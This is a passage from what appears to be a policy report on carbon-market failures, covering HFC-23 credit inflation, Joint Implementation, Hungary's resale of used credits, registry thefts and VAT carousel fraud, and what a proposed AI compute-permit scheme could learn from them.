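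300 × 11,700 = 3.51 million credits.

Elsworth and Worthington's figures for 2009 imply a price of about €11 a credit. At that price, the waste gas earns the factory €38.6 million, more than two and a half times as much as the product. The ratio and the product price are illustrative, but the result does not depend on their exact values.

The factory now has a financial incentive to produce waste. If it improved its process to produce only two tons of waste per 100 tons of product, it would lose €12.9 million a year. Each additional ton of HCFC-22 earns 351 credits, worth about €3,860, so the factory could profit even from product it threw away, as long as making it and burning the waste cost less than that.

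Such a ton would leave the climate worse off. The factory burns the additional HFC-23, so the air is no cleaner than if it had produced none, yet the 351 credits allow European companies to emit 351 more tons of carbon dioxide. A meter on the incinerator would accurately record the amount burned. The error is in the baseline, which assumes that the factory would have produced the same waste without the credits.

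By 2009, HFC-23 projects supplied 59% of the UN credits that companies surrendered in the EU market. Elsworth and Worthington cite evidence that appeared to show many factories adjusting their production to maximise their income from credits. Calel and colleagues report that credits sometimes encouraged projects to increase emissions, and that developers manipulated many applications to show nonexistent cuts.

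Governments could have ordered factories to burn the HFC-23. The United States, Canada and Mexico tried to regulate the gas under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but China and India, whose factories were earning the credits, opposed them. Once a law requires a factory to burn its waste, the burning is no longer additional, so it stops earning credits. A credit scheme can therefore give governments a reason to resist a direct rule that would achieve the same result for less money.

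The European Commission could not intervene in the UN's decisions, because the EU had in effect let the UN issue credits for its market. Instead, from 2013, it restricted imports of certain types of credit.

### Credits from countries with room to spare

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, capped the emissions of many industrial countries. Under its Joint Implementation mechanism, a project in one of these countries could earn credits and sell them to another capped country. The host country had to give up one unit of its own national allowance for each credit it issued. In principle, this kept total emissions within the caps even if a credit was false, because the host would have to cut its own emissions further.

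The protection failed where the host country had more allowances than it needed. Russia and Ukraine had received caps far above their actual emissions, which had fallen steeply with their economies after 1990. If a Ukrainian official approved a doubtful project, the country gave up only allowances that would otherwise have gone unused.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation Reduced GHG Emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, used project documents to judge whether claims of additionality were plausible in a random sample of 60 projects, and looked more closely at the six largest project types. Joint Implementation had issued about 870 million credits by then. They concluded that roughly three quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts, and that the credits may have allowed world emissions to rise by about 600 million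 tons. These estimates depend on judgements about what would have happened without the credits, so they are much less certain than a count of missing biodiesel plants, but they are far larger than the 2.1 million tons that Germany has withdrawn.

Buyer liability would have done little to prevent this. A refiner can send someone to check whether a biodiesel plant exists, but a visit can't show whether a Ukrainian company would have carried out its project without credits. Buyers also have little reason to fear cancellation if the host government has approved the credit under the rules.

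European companies had a reason to use UN credits even when they had spare allowances, because the credits were cheaper. Elsworth and Worthington found that the steelmaker Corus had 9.6 million more allowances than it needed in 2009 but still surrendered 666,000 UN credits, which let it keep more allowances to sell or save. This was legal, and it suggests that buyers choose credits on price rather than quality unless they expect to bear the loss from a bad one.

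### What an AI safety credit would reward

A regulator might let AI developers earn credits for safety work and use them in place of compute permits. This is hypothetical, but it would be a natural extension of a scheme like Christoph's, since many carbon markets accept credits alongside allowances.

Fabrication would be the easier problem because an auditor can check whether a research team exists, what it spent and what it produced. Counting papers would be a poor test, since AI models can write them in bulk. But there would be few large sellers, so a regulator could visit all of them before issuing any credits. It could also publish every project so that rival researchers could point out fake or copied work.

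Inflation would be much harder to control. Suppose a developer gets one credit for each $1 million increase in its annual safety spending, and each credit replaces a $250,000 permit for 10^23 FLOP. The developer spent $40 million last year and had already planned to spend $60 million this year. It earns 20 credits, worth $5 million, and can use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP without doing any more safety research than it had planned.

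The regulator could instead assume that spending would grow by 50% anyway. This developer would then correctly earn nothing. But a developer that had planned to stay at $40 million and raised its spending to $55 million because of the credits would also earn nothing. To treat both correctly, the regulator would have to know what each had planned to spend, and the developers would know which answers would earn them credits.

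Developers could also relabel work they do for commercial reasons as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell. Credits for finding and fixing dangerous flaws would reproduce the HFC-23 problem, because a developer could earn more credits by letting more flaws into an early version and then fixing them.

Even safety credits issued for real work would lack a common unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* warns that carbon credits can differ greatly in how long the benefit lasts and whether it is additional, although the market may treat them as equivalent. Carbon project developers at least all claim savings in tons of emissions, but nobody knows how many FLOP of additional training a year of safety research would offset, so the exchange rate would be a political decision.

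A credit for a model not trained would be measured in the same unit as the permits, which makes it look simpler, but anyone could announce a cancelled run at almost no cost. A developer might say that it had cancelled a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and claim 900 credits, worth $225 million. The regulator could demand evidence of a serious plan, such as reserved chips and a prepared data set. That would exclude the least serious claims, but it would also pay developers to prepare large runs just to cancel them.

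The developer might also carry out the run a year later, when better algorithms would make it cheaper, or rent its chips to a rival that trained a similar model. By then, the buyer of the 900 credits would have used them. If the regulator cancelled the credits, the buyer could surrender replacements, but the model it had trained with the false ones would still exist. An AI scheme would therefore need to check credits before anyone used them.

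A developer that already holds permits does not need a credit for restraint. If it cancels the run, it can sell its 900 permits for the same $225 million, and the regulator does not have to guess what the developer would otherwise have done. Total compute stays within the cap. This works only if permits are scarce. If the developer had been given 900 permits it never intended to use, selling them would raise actual compute, just as Ukraine's spare allowances raised actual emissions.

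Safety research does not free any permits, so a regulator that wanted more of it would do better to pay for it in money rather than credits, perhaps using revenue from permit auctions. The regulator would still risk paying for work that developers would have done anyway, but that mistake would waste public money without allowing anybody to train a larger model.

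## Reused credits and stolen permits

A credit that represents a real cut in emissions can still cause harm if somebody later uses it twice or steals it. Both happened in the EU carbon market between January 2010 and January 2011. The registries showed where the units had gone, but few officials had the power to act.

### How Hungary sold credits that factories had already used

Hungary had to account for the same emissions in two systems. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the country needed one national unit for every ton it emitted. Like Russia and Ukraine, it had far more of these units than it needed. Under the EU scheme, its factories could surrender UN credits in place of some of their allowances. The High Court of Justice's *Deutsche Bank AG v Total Global Steel Ltd* (2012), an English judgment about a later sale of the credits, explains how a government could resell credits that factories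 had already used. In Hungary, it worked like this:

1. A factory emitted a ton of carbon dioxide and surrendered a UN credit to the government.
2. The government could have counted that credit toward its Kyoto target, but it set aside one of its spare national units instead.
3. The credit stayed in the government's account, and the government sold it. Credits fetched more than national units and were easier to sell.
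4. A buyer outside the EU could then use the credit to cover another ton.

The accounts balanced because one credit and one national unit covered two tons of emissions. But the national unit would otherwise have gone unused, so a one-ton cut in a developing country allowed two tons of emissions elsewhere. Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) called this laundering, but noted that it was not illegal.

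Hungary's environment ministry, the Környezetvédelmi és Vízügyi Minisztérium, wrote in its report to parliament, *Jelentés a visszavonultatott CER egységek értékesítésével kapcsolatban* (2010), that EU law had required governments to cancel surrendered credits from 2005 to 2007. From 2008, according to the ministry, the law let governments keep the credits to meet their Kyoto targets and did not forbid them to sell any they could spare. The ministry also reported that a European Commission official had told the Hungarian government that the Commission opposed such sales, but that selling used credits outside the EU did not break EU law. Japan, the most likely destination, had no objection to its companies using the credits for their voluntary targets, according to ENN.

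### From Budapest to the Paris exchange

In March 2010, the ministry sold credits to a Hungarian company, Hungarian Energy Power, for about €9.10 each, roughly 80% of the exchange price. The credits sold at a discount because the contract banned anyone from selling or using them in the EU market. Hungarian Energy Power sold them to Microdyne, a London company, which sold them to Mourinio in Hong Kong. Mourinio sold them to Total Global Steel, a London metals trader, which sold 492,000 of them to Deutsche Bank for an average of €11.66 each.

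The price had therefore risen by €2.56 a credit, or about €1.26 million on Deutsche Bank's purchases alone. Hungarian Energy Power and Microdyne told the ministry that they had passed the prohibition on to their buyers. By May, the ministry still had not found out how the credits had got back into the EU market. The registry was little help because it recorded transfers between accounts, not the contracts behind them. It showed the credits moving straight from Hungarian Energy Power to Total Global Steel and did not show the two companies in between or any restriction.

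Deutsche Bank was an unlikely victim because its Budapest office had proposed the resale to the Hungarian government in November 2008 and offered to handle it for a 6% commission. The bank withdrew a year later, apparently for fear of damaging the carbon market and its own reputation, but its London traders then bought the same kind of credit.

Reports differ on the size of the sale because they count different things. Climate Action Network wrote of nearly 2 million credits, and Probe International (2010) of some 1.7 million. The second figure matches the 1,743,894 credits the government planned to sell, but according to the High Court, it sold 793,000. The ministry ended the contract in April, with about 950,000 credits still in its account.

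One member of the BlueNext exchange in Paris told the ministry it had bought 7,000 used credits there. At least ten members ended up with used credits, so 7,000 is only a minimum for the number traded on the exchange. BlueNext suspended spot trading (trading for immediate delivery) from 17 to 22 March. The Commission had already published the serial numbers of all used credits, but the exchange had no system for automatically checking its own credits against the list.

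### A retirement account

The Commission had partly anticipated the problem. In December 2009, it added a check to the central log that every transfer in the EU market had to pass through. The check rejected any attempt to surrender a credit twice, so the resold credits probably did not cover any extra emissions inside the EU. But it did not stop people from trading used credits, so a buyer could still pay full price for a credit that no European factory could use.

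Deutsche Bank sued Total Global Steel, which argued that the law allowed factories to reuse credits. The judge ruled that EU law let a factory exchange a credit for an allowance only once. He added that if the law had allowed reuse, the Commission could not lawfully have prevented it with a software check that the registry rules did not mention. IEMA's *Contracts and ETS compliance* reports that the bank won €4,182,000, or €8.50 a credit.

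The lasting solution came on 19 April 2010, when the central log began blocking governments from transferring used credits anywhere except to a retirement account. An amendment in October wrote this rule into law. *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (Sartor, 2011) explains that nobody can resell a credit once it is in that account. The change came early enough to prevent a much larger problem, since eleven countries held almost 62 million used credits in March 2010.

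### Stolen passwords and a bomb scare

The first thefts relied on phishing, in which a thief poses as a trusted organization to obtain someone's password. In January 2010, an employee of Armstrong, a flooring manufacturer, received an email that appeared to come from the German registry and replied with the company's account details. Within hours, the thieves had moved all 22,000 of Armstrong's allowances to accounts in Denmark and Britain, according to *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on the lawsuit that followed.

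In November 2010, thieves got into the Romanian account of the cement maker Holcim. Holcim told the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Holcim (Romania) v Commission* (2016) that the thieves sent one million allowances to Italy and 600,000 to Liechtenstein. Carbon Pulse's *Holcim launches appeal with EU’s top court over 2010 EUA thefts* reports that the allowances passed through accounts in four more countries within hours. The thieves' buyers or intermediaries then sold them on exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam.

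The largest wave of thefts came in January 2011. *Are you a victim of stolen carbon credits*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, reports that thieves took 488,000 allowances from an Austrian government account on 10 January. On 18 January, they took 300,000 from Halyps, a Greek cement company, and 1.3 million from the Czech registry, whose operator had evacuated its building because of a bomb scare. The next day, the Commission suspended transfers in every national registry.

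EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* put the total at up to 2 million allowances, while HFW put it at over 3 million, worth about €45 million. Much of the difference seems to arise because HFW includes one million of Holcim's allowances among the January thefts, although the court judgment dates Holcim's loss to November. Without that million, HFW's figures add up to about 2.1 million, close to EurActiv's total.

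In April 2010, an EU committee had already approved minimum identity checks for anyone opening an account and rules that let registries suspend suspicious accounts. The requirements took effect in October, but by 24 January 2011 only half of the 27 member states had introduced them. According to Sartor, the countries where thieves succeeded that month were reportedly among those that had not. Some governments said they could not afford the security measures. A Commission official told EurActiv that spending tens of thousands of euros could have prevented millions in losses.

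A government that skipped the upgrade saved money, while companies in other countries bore part of the risk. When the Commission suspended transfers, it closed well-protected registries along with the rest. One analyst predicted that the suspension would cost carbon traders about €70 million a week. By late February, only ten registries had permission to reopen.

The market kept working fairly well, partly because futures contracts, which made up about 80% of daily trading, continued. Factories could also use their new free allowances to cover the previous year's emissions, so most did not need to buy any before the April deadline. Sartor points out that a similar suspension at the end of 2012 would have been more serious, because factories could not have borrowed from their 2013 allowances.

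### Why serial numbers were not enough

Every allowance had a unique serial number and could move only between registry accounts, so a thief could not alter or hide it like a stolen physical good. In principle, officials could have found each stolen allowance, published its serial number and stopped anyone from selling or surrendering it.

Holcim asked the Commission to have its stolen allowances frozen, but the Commission replied that it had no power to do so and that transaction information was confidential for five years. In February 2011, it declined to set up a central list of stolen serial numbers because it lacked the legal power to disclose them, according to ICIS Heren's *Trail of the EUAs stolen in recent hacker attacks* (2011). Traders had to rely on what national registries chose to publish.

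Holcim sued the EU for compensation and lost. The Court of Justice held that the rules let the Commission suspend access to a whole registry if a security breach threatened the system, but not block particular stolen allowances.

The court did not accept that confidentiality left victims helpless, because police and prosecutors could obtain registry data and pass it on. But that route was slow. The stolen allowances had crossed several borders within hours. Romanian prosecutors asked for help in January 2011, and the EU's anti-fraud office sent them 300 gigabytes of data in April, almost five months after the theft.

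Holcim recovered about 695,000 of its 1.6 million stolen allowances. Other companies, including ScottishPower and International Power, surrendered some of the rest to cover their own emissions, according to *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit*. The Commission allowed this because it considered stolen allowances legally valid for compliance.

Sweden intercepted about 200,000 of the allowances stolen from Austria, and registry officials reported that Britain, Germany and Estonia had frozen some of those stolen from the Czech Republic. A victim's chance of recovering allowances therefore depended partly on where the thief had sent them.

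A published list of stolen serial numbers would have let buyers check an allowance before paying, much as they could have checked Hungary's used credits. There were good reasons to keep some registry data secret, since a company's trades can reveal its business plans, but such a list does not need to name the companies holding the stolen allowances.

### Who owns a stolen allowance

Publishing serial numbers would not have settled who should bear the loss if someone had already bought a stolen allowance. That depended on each country's property law, and the first English trial showed how uncertain the answer could be.

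A company called Zen offered 21,000 of Armstrong's stolen allowances to Winnington, a British commodities trader. Winnington asked for identity documents and received only some of them. It also asked Zen to confirm that it owned the account the allowances had come from. Zen never answered, but Winnington paid it €267,645 anyway. Winnington had already passed the allowances to a broker for resale, at a profit of €4,855.

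Armstrong won, even though Winnington no longer had the allowances. The judge found that Winnington had either shut its eyes to the risk of theft or recklessly failed to make the inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would have made. A trader could therefore be liable for the full value of a purchase on which it had earned less than 2%, which is a strong reason to investigate the seller.

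The judgment did not settle the harder case of a buyer who has done nothing wrong. The judge decided that an allowance was property but not what kind, and he thought the thief had gained a form of legal title by controlling Armstrong's account. Clifford Chance criticizes this view of title because English law traditionally does not let people transfer a better title than they have. The allowances were stolen from a German account, so German law might have determined who owned them, but neither side seems to have argued this.

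An EU regulation of 2011 made the law clearer by providing that a buyer who acts in good faith becomes the owner, free of any defect in the seller's title. Suppose a thief takes 1,000 allowances from company A and sells them to an honest buyer, company B, for €14,000. Under the EU rule, B keeps the allowances and A has to recover its money from the thief. If A could reclaim the allowances, B would lose €14,000, and later buyers would have to investigate every previous owner of every allowance.

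The rule leaves the loss with the company whose account the thief entered, which is usually better able than the buyer to prevent the theft. Buyers still have a reason to ask questions, because a buyer that ignores obvious warnings is not acting in good faith. National courts decide what good faith requires, so the same purchase might be protected in one country but not in another. The recitals to the EU's registry regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, still protect good-faith buyers and rule out reversing a completed transaction because of fraud.

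### A single registry and slower transfers

In 2012, the EU replaced the national registries with a single Union Registry, which the European Commission describes in *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. This removed the weakest national databases. National administrators still open, suspend and close accounts, so a careless administrator can open one for a criminal.

Companies must also have a second person approve transfers. If this had applied to Armstrong, the employee's password would not have been enough to empty its account. Approval works best on a separate device, such as a phone or a security token, because a virus might capture passwords from both employees' computers.

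Sartor also describes a proposal to delay transfers for several hours, so that someone could spot a theft before the allowances left. The EU later adopted delays and lists of trusted accounts that a company approves in advance. These make it harder for a thief to send allowances straight to a new account.

A delay helps only if the owner notices the theft in time. Holcim formally notified the Commission eight days after its allowances disappeared, although it may have discovered the loss sooner. A delay of a few hours is therefore much more useful if the registry immediately alerts someone other than the person whose password the thief used.

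In 2015, the European Court of Auditors' *Integrita a uplatňovanie systému EU ETS* found that registry security had improved significantly but that serious weaknesses remained. There were significant shortcomings in how member states checked new accounts, monitored transactions and cooperated with regulators. Data protection rules still prevented the Commission from monitoring transactions adequately, and the auditors recommended monitoring cross-border transactions at EU level. They also found that the legal definition of an allowance was not clear enough.

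The member states' governments replied that many of these concerns had already been addressed. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 06/2015* (2015) cited harmonized rules for opening accounts and the classification of allowances as financial instruments, which would bring trading under closer supervision. But the auditors mostly complained about how well national officials applied the rules, and more rules would not necessarily fix that.

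### What a compute registry would need

A registry for compute permits would have some advantages over the European one. If only a dozen developers needed permits, a thief would have few possible buyers, and each could phone the apparent seller before paying. Developers also plan large training runs well in advance, so a transfer delay of a day or two would cause them little trouble. The regulator could limit accounts to developers and a few approved traders, whereas anyone could hold EU allowances.

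But each account would be worth much more. The developer in the earlier example needed 900 permits worth $225 million for one run, while Holcim's 1.6 million allowances were worth about €25 million. A rival or a hostile government might also steal permits to stop a run rather than to sell them.

The registry's first task would be to make retirement final. If the 900 permits returned to circulation, another developer could use them for an equally large run. The rule must bind governments as well as companies, since the seller in Hungary was the state. An international scheme should also use the same unit for countries and companies, because otherwise a government with surplus country units could retire those and resell the company units.

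Mistakes are hard to correct when retirement is final. In 2010, two Hungarian companies accidentally surrendered too many units and asked the registry to reverse the transactions. A compute registry could wait a few days before completing each surrender, to give developers time to correct errors without letting officials bring used permits back later.

The countries in a joint market would also need a single authoritative record. Otherwise, a developer might use the same permit in two countries before their registries had synchronized. The EU could give the Commission control of its registry, but the United States and China would probably not trust each other with that role. Each could keep a complete copy of the record, and every transfer could require approval from both governments, but this would give each a veto over the other's market.

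Somebody must also have the legal power to freeze individual permits and publish their serial numbers. After its own experience, Hungary's environment ministry proposed that registries should be able to inspect a suspect account within 24 hours and have it suspended on a justified request. A compute regulator would need similar powers, but developers might abuse them by falsely reporting thefts to delay a rival. If a freeze left idle 50,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, it would cost the rival $2.4 million a day. A freeze should therefore expire after a few days unless a court extends it, and anyone who knowingly makes a false report should pay for the delay.

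An innocent buyer of a stolen permit should be able to keep it, as under the EU rule, because the permit still covers only one unit of compute. The registry should reject a used permit even if the buyer is innocent, because using it again would break the cap, and leave the buyer to recover its money from the seller. Deutsche Bank waited more than two years for a judgment, which would be too long for a developer waiting to start a run, so the scheme might need a fund that compensates buyers in cash immediately and then pursues the seller.

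### Counting the same compute or audit twice

Companies can count the same activity twice even when a registry retires every permit correctly. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, companies receive allowances for the computation they perform. Suppose a cloud company runs 100 units of inference for a customer and both report it as their own. With a benchmark of 1, each receives 100 allowances, although the chips performed only 100 units in total. To prevent this, the scheme would need to assign each hour of each chip's time to one company and reject any overlapping claim.

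The same problem can arise when a developer surrenders permits. A developer with one run in the United States and another in Malaysia might show both governments the same receipt for 900 permits. The registry could prevent this by giving each run its own number and recording that number against the permits that cover the run. Inspectors would still have to find any run the developer had not registered.

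Safety audits would need similar treatment if they changed the number of permits a developer owed. In the earlier example, a multiplier of 0.8 saved $40 million on one run. If the developer could reuse that audit for a second run of equal size, it would save another $40 million even though no one had examined the second model. Two countries could reasonably accept the same audit of one model, but each audit should name the run it covers, and the registry should refuse to apply it to any other.

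After training, the auditor could also record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its files that changes whenever the files do. This would show whether the developer later substituted a different model. But even a trivial update would change the fingerprint, and a new audit each time would be wasteful. The regulator, rather than software, would have to decide how much a model can change before its old score stops being valid.

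Checking serial numbers also cannot catch two different certificates that describe the same work. Chevron's duplicate fuel credits came from diesel that had already earned credits, so a search for repeated serial numbers might have found nothing wrong. An AI registry would have to identify the chips, runs and models themselves, and inspectors would have to check that those identities were real.

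## Tax fraud carried out through permit trading

Traders can charge value-added tax (VAT) on genuine permits and keep it instead of paying it to the government, even if the registry blocks every used or stolen permit. Criminals took several billion euros this way through the EU carbon market in 2008 and 2009, roughly a hundred times the value of the allowances that hackers stole from registries.

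### How a trader disappears with the tax

European businesses add VAT to their prices, subtract the VAT they have paid on their own purchases and send the difference to the tax authority. When a business sells to another business across an EU border, however, the seller charges no VAT. Baert (2026), in *Targeting VAT fraud*, explains how criminals exploit this break in the chain. With allowances at €15 and VAT at 20%, the fraud works like this:

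1. A German company sells 100,000 allowances to a French trader for €1.5 million, without VAT.
2. The trader resells them to another French company for €1.5 million plus €300,000 in VAT.
3. The trader should pay the €300,000 to the French treasury but vanishes with it.
4. The other French company claims back the €300,000 it paid, and the treasury refunds it.

The treasury has now refunded money it never received. The company that claimed the refund may be honest. Criminals often add more companies to the chain to confuse investigators. In a carousel, the same gang controls the whole chain, sells the allowances back to Germany without VAT, and repeats the fraud.

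The trader can also afford to undercut every honest seller. If it sells the allowances at €14 instead of €15, it collects €1.68 million including VAT. The allowances cost €1.5 million, so it still makes €180,000. It would break even at €12.50. Buyers therefore have a reason to deal with the criminal, though a very low price is also one of the few warning signs they get.

### Why allowances were ideal

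Gangs had run this fraud for years with mobile phones and computer chips, which are valuable for their size but have to be shipped across borders. Allowances were easier to use because they need no shipping, are interchangeable and can be transferred almost instantly. Anyone could trade them without a financial licence, because EU law did not yet classify them as financial instruments. Registries also checked the identity of new account holders far less strictly than banks check their customers.

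The French exchange BlueNext also appealed to fraudsters because, Calel and colleagues report, it offered traders immediate VAT refunds, while most businesses had to wait one to three months. A gang that controls both French companies gains nothing when one pays VAT to the other. It profits only when the treasury pays the refund, so a delay gives officials time to notice that the company that collected the VAT has not passed it on. With immediate refunds and one round every working day, the gang in the example could steal €6 million in a month using the same 100,000 allowances.

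Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that the fraud had cost taxpayers about €5 billion over 18 months and accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries. Calel and colleagues cite later estimates of €5 billion to €10 billion. At €3 of VAT per allowance, even a €5 billion loss means that tax went unpaid on about 1.7 billion allowances. The market covered only about 2 billion tons of emissions a year, so the gangs must have sold many of the same allowances repeatedly.

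The 90% figure probably refers to trading for immediate delivery, which the fraud relied on. Most carbon trading was in futures, so the figure can hardly apply to the whole market.

### Three changes in the rules

The best evidence that most of this trading was fraudulent is that daily volumes on BlueNext fell by more than 90% immediately after France exempted allowances from VAT in 2009. Factories still needed as many allowances as before. Some honest traders may have left at the same time, but it is hard to see why a tax exemption would drive most of them away.

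Several countries kept VAT on allowances, including Italy, where daily volumes on an exchange for immediate delivery rose more than a hundredfold within a few months. The number of participants nearly tripled to over 150, and many of the newcomers shared a business address. The exchange soon suspended trading because of "presumed unlawful" activity. A Dutch exchange also had unusual spikes in trading and closed a few months later.

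Denmark had some of the weakest identity checks in Europe. During the fraud, its registry accounted for about 45% of all new accounts and 40% of allowance transactions, although the country had only a small share of Europe's industry. New account openings fell quickly once the registry required identification. When it extended the requirement to existing customers, it closed more than 1,000 accounts, some of which may have belonged to honest people who didn't complete the paperwork.

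France's success may have worsened Italy's problem, and Denmark's weak checks gave criminals access to buyers across Europe. A country that joins an international permit market therefore depends on the other members' tax rules and identity checks.

### Making the buyer account for the tax

The main European remedy is the reverse charge, which makes the buyer responsible for the VAT instead of the seller. In the example, the French trader would receive only €1.5 million, with no VAT to steal. The buyer would record €300,000 as VAT owed and deduct the same amount as VAT on a purchase, so it would neither pay VAT nor receive a refund.

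EU governments approved the VAT reverse charge for allowances in 2010 and later extended it to other goods, including phones, laptops and metals. It remains optional. *The implementation and impact of the VAT reverse charge mechanism* (Monda and Megne, 2026) found that 22 of the 27 member states use it for allowances, more than for any other category.

The legal basis for it is temporary. Governments have extended it three times, and it expires on 31 December 2026. On 1 October, the European Commission proposed another extension, to 30 June 2030, according to Sigmalive's *Κομισιόν* (2026). Companies will then have to start reporting cross-border sales to tax authorities almost in real time. The European Parliament backed the extension on 25 November, according to APA-OTS's *SPÖ-Regner* (2026), a press release from Austria's Social Democrats. But the Council makes the final decision, and every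 national government has to agree to changes in tax law there.

If the rule lapsed, a country could ask for an individual exemption, but the Commission can take up to eight months just to propose one. The EU also has an emergency procedure for "sudden and massive fraud", which is meant to take about a month, but it expires on the same day as the rule. No country has ever used it, partly because tax authorities struggle to gather the required evidence in time.

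Monda and Megne report that tax authorities generally consider the reverse charge effective, though fraud may move to other products or countries. *Effects of the Reverse Charge Mechanism on VAT Gaps* (Bohne, Hines and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in the difference between the VAT that each country should collect and what it does collect after countries adopted the reverse charge. This could mean that the fraud moved elsewhere. But missing traders take only about 1% to 3% of the EU's VAT revenue, so even a complete success in one small market might not show up in national totals. For allowances, the collapse in trading on BlueNext is more informative.

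The existing rule would not cover compute permits, because it applies only to the EU carbon market's allowances and other units that companies can use to comply there. It did not cover the separate national market Germany created for emissions from fuels, so Germany had to request its own exemption in 2021. That exemption also ends on 31 December 2026, according to VATupdate's *Germany's VAT Special Measure on Emission Allowances Extended to Combat Fraud* (2024). The EU list does include integrated circuits, so the reverse charge could apply to some sales of AI chips but not to permits for using them.

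Criminals may well try the scheme with new kinds of permit. In AFME's *Joint Industry Call to Sustain Protections Against VAT Fraud* (2026), energy and trading associations say that fraudsters have already attempted it with gas and electricity certificates. They give no details, and they are lobbying for a permanent reverse charge. Their members have a good reason to want one, because a company that unknowingly buys from a missing trader may face a long audit and lose its right to deduct the VAT. The claim is still plausible, because these certificates are valuable, standardised and electronic, as compute permits would be.

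### Licences, identity checks and prosecutions

The reverse charge removes the money that a missing trader hopes to steal. Financial regulation makes it harder to become a missing trader, because a firm whose business is dealing in financial instruments generally needs a licence and has to identify its customers.

When the fraud began, EU financial law covered allowance futures but not allowances sold for immediate delivery. In 2013, an exchange in Britain brought its allowance trades under that law by selling allowances through futures contracts that matured after one day. The EU later classified allowances themselves as financial instruments.

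These rules would have made the Danish and Italian frauds much more difficult. A gang can register a company cheaply and abandon it after a few weeks, but it would not want to spend months obtaining a licence each time. The rules also help against price manipulation, which identity checks alone would not prevent. However, they are costly, and a law that treated a factory that buys allowances once a year like an investment bank would discourage small firms from trading.

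Police had arrested more than 100 people by December 2010. Courts have since convicted dozens, some of whom received prison sentences of more than ten years. Several financial institutions also faced prosecution. In 2012 BlueNext settled with the French government for €32 million, less than 1% of the lowest estimate of the loss, and it closed later that year.

Prosecution also comes late. Tax authorities often receive sales figures only monthly or quarterly, and by then a missing trader may have disappeared. Many use a false name or another company's VAT number, and gangs move the proceeds abroad. Long prison sentences may deter some organisers, but the French VAT exemption stopped most of the suspicious trading on BlueNext before any court convicted anyone.

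### Is emissions trading to blame?

Sartor argued in 2011 that weak governance, not emissions trading itself, caused the crimes in the carbon market, and Sigman had taken a similar view the year before. Sartor pointed out that missing traders also exploit the markets for phones, computer chips and designer clothes, yet nobody concludes that these markets should not exist, just as people do not give up on banking because criminals rob banks. The frauds did not change the number of allowances, so the cap on emissions held.

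The French government ended most of the suspicious trading by changing one tax rule, while factories continued to buy and sell allowances. This suggests that the fraud depended on the tax rule and was not inherent in permit markets.

Sartor also saw no meaningful effect on the allowance price, but this finding is less certain. Calel and colleagues cite an estimate that the fraud lowered prices by €2 to €3 in 2008 and 2009, or about 12% to 18% of the average price in those years. Some effect is likely, since missing traders could profit while selling at a discount. Sartor relied on a price chart that included the financial crisis, which could easily have hidden a change of this size. The crisis also makes the estimate uncertain. If it is roughly right, the fraud weakened the incentive to cut emissions.

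Phones also differ from allowances in a more basic way. People would buy phones whatever governments did about pollution, so tax authorities have to police phone sales anyway, but allowances exist only because governments created them. If Denmark had ordered its factories to install filters instead, criminals would have had no allowances to trade and no reason to open accounts in its registry. The comparison to banks is also weak, because banks are among the most closely supervised businesses in the world. Sartor himself wrote that a valuable international market needs proper protections, and quoted a French commission that had called Europe's regulation of the allowance market "light, incomplete and heterogeneous".

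So Sartor is right that a permit market can exist without this fraud, but preventing it is still extra work that comes with choosing a permit market over a direct rule. The work is fairly small in this case. The reverse charge needs a change in the law and some adjustments to companies' accounts, but no inspectors at factories. Identity checks need some staff, though far fewer than measuring emissions would. Europe lost so much money because its governments acted only after the gangs had arrived, even though they already knew about the fraud from the phone trade.

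Getting the necessary decisions made may be harder than paying for them. Environmental regulators cannot change VAT law, and tax authorities do not normally decide who may open a registry account. The Commission could write common rules, but it had limited power over countries that applied them badly. A direct rule on factory emissions would not have required this cooperation.

### What compute permits would need

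Missing traders could exploit a permit market that included European countries, but not a purely American one, because the United States has no VAT. VAT at 20% on the 900 permits in the earlier example would be $45 million.

Every participating country with a VAT should therefore adopt the reverse charge for compute permits before the first sale. Criminals can move to whichever country is slowest to change its tax law, so no country's companies should be able to trade until its law is ready. The registry should also verify who really owns each company that applies for an account, and why it wants to trade. Comparing addresses would have raised suspicions about many of the new Italian traders.

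The registry should share its records with tax authorities automatically, because it records a transfer as soon as it happens, whereas the tax return may arrive months later. Software could flag a new account that receives 50 permits from abroad and sells them all the same day. It could also track total trading volume. If the regulator had issued 10,000 permits and sales in one month totaled 200,000, each permit would have been sold 20 times on average, which developers' own needs could hardly explain.

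A simpler approach would be to let only regulated developers hold permits. A company with data centers and hundreds of engineers cannot easily vanish, and officials could get to know a dozen account holders personally. The rule would need to set a minimum size for developers, or a gang could rent a few chips and register as one. Even then, a real developer might sell 900 permits, collect $45 million in VAT and go bankrupt before paying it to the treasury, so the reverse charge would still be worth having.

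The restriction would make an already thin market thinner. Suppose one developer wants to sell 200 permits in March and another will need them in June. A trader could buy them in March and hold them until June. Without traders, the seller has to wait or find a rival willing to buy early, probably at a discount. A developer that wanted 900 permits would also have to ask its competitors, revealing that it was planning a large run, whereas a broker could keep the buyer's name secret.

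It would also exclude people with good reasons to buy. The EU let charities and individuals open accounts, so anyone who thought the cap was too generous could buy allowances and leave them unused. An AI safety group could do the same with compute permits, which would keep those permits from developers until the group sold them or they expired.

One proposal Sartor lists is a compromise that would let regulated companies and traders approved by a financial regulator hold accounts. For compute, a few approved banks or brokers might be enough to connect buyers with sellers, and the regulator could watch each one closely. The regulator could also admit charities that agreed never to resell.

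Alternatively, the regulator could run a monthly auction, buying permits from sellers and selling them to buyers. Developers would not learn who wanted the permits, and the regulator could withhold the VAT instead of paying it to the seller. The state would have to run the market as well as police it, but a monthly auction for a dozen developers should not need a large staff.

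## Private auditors and who pays them

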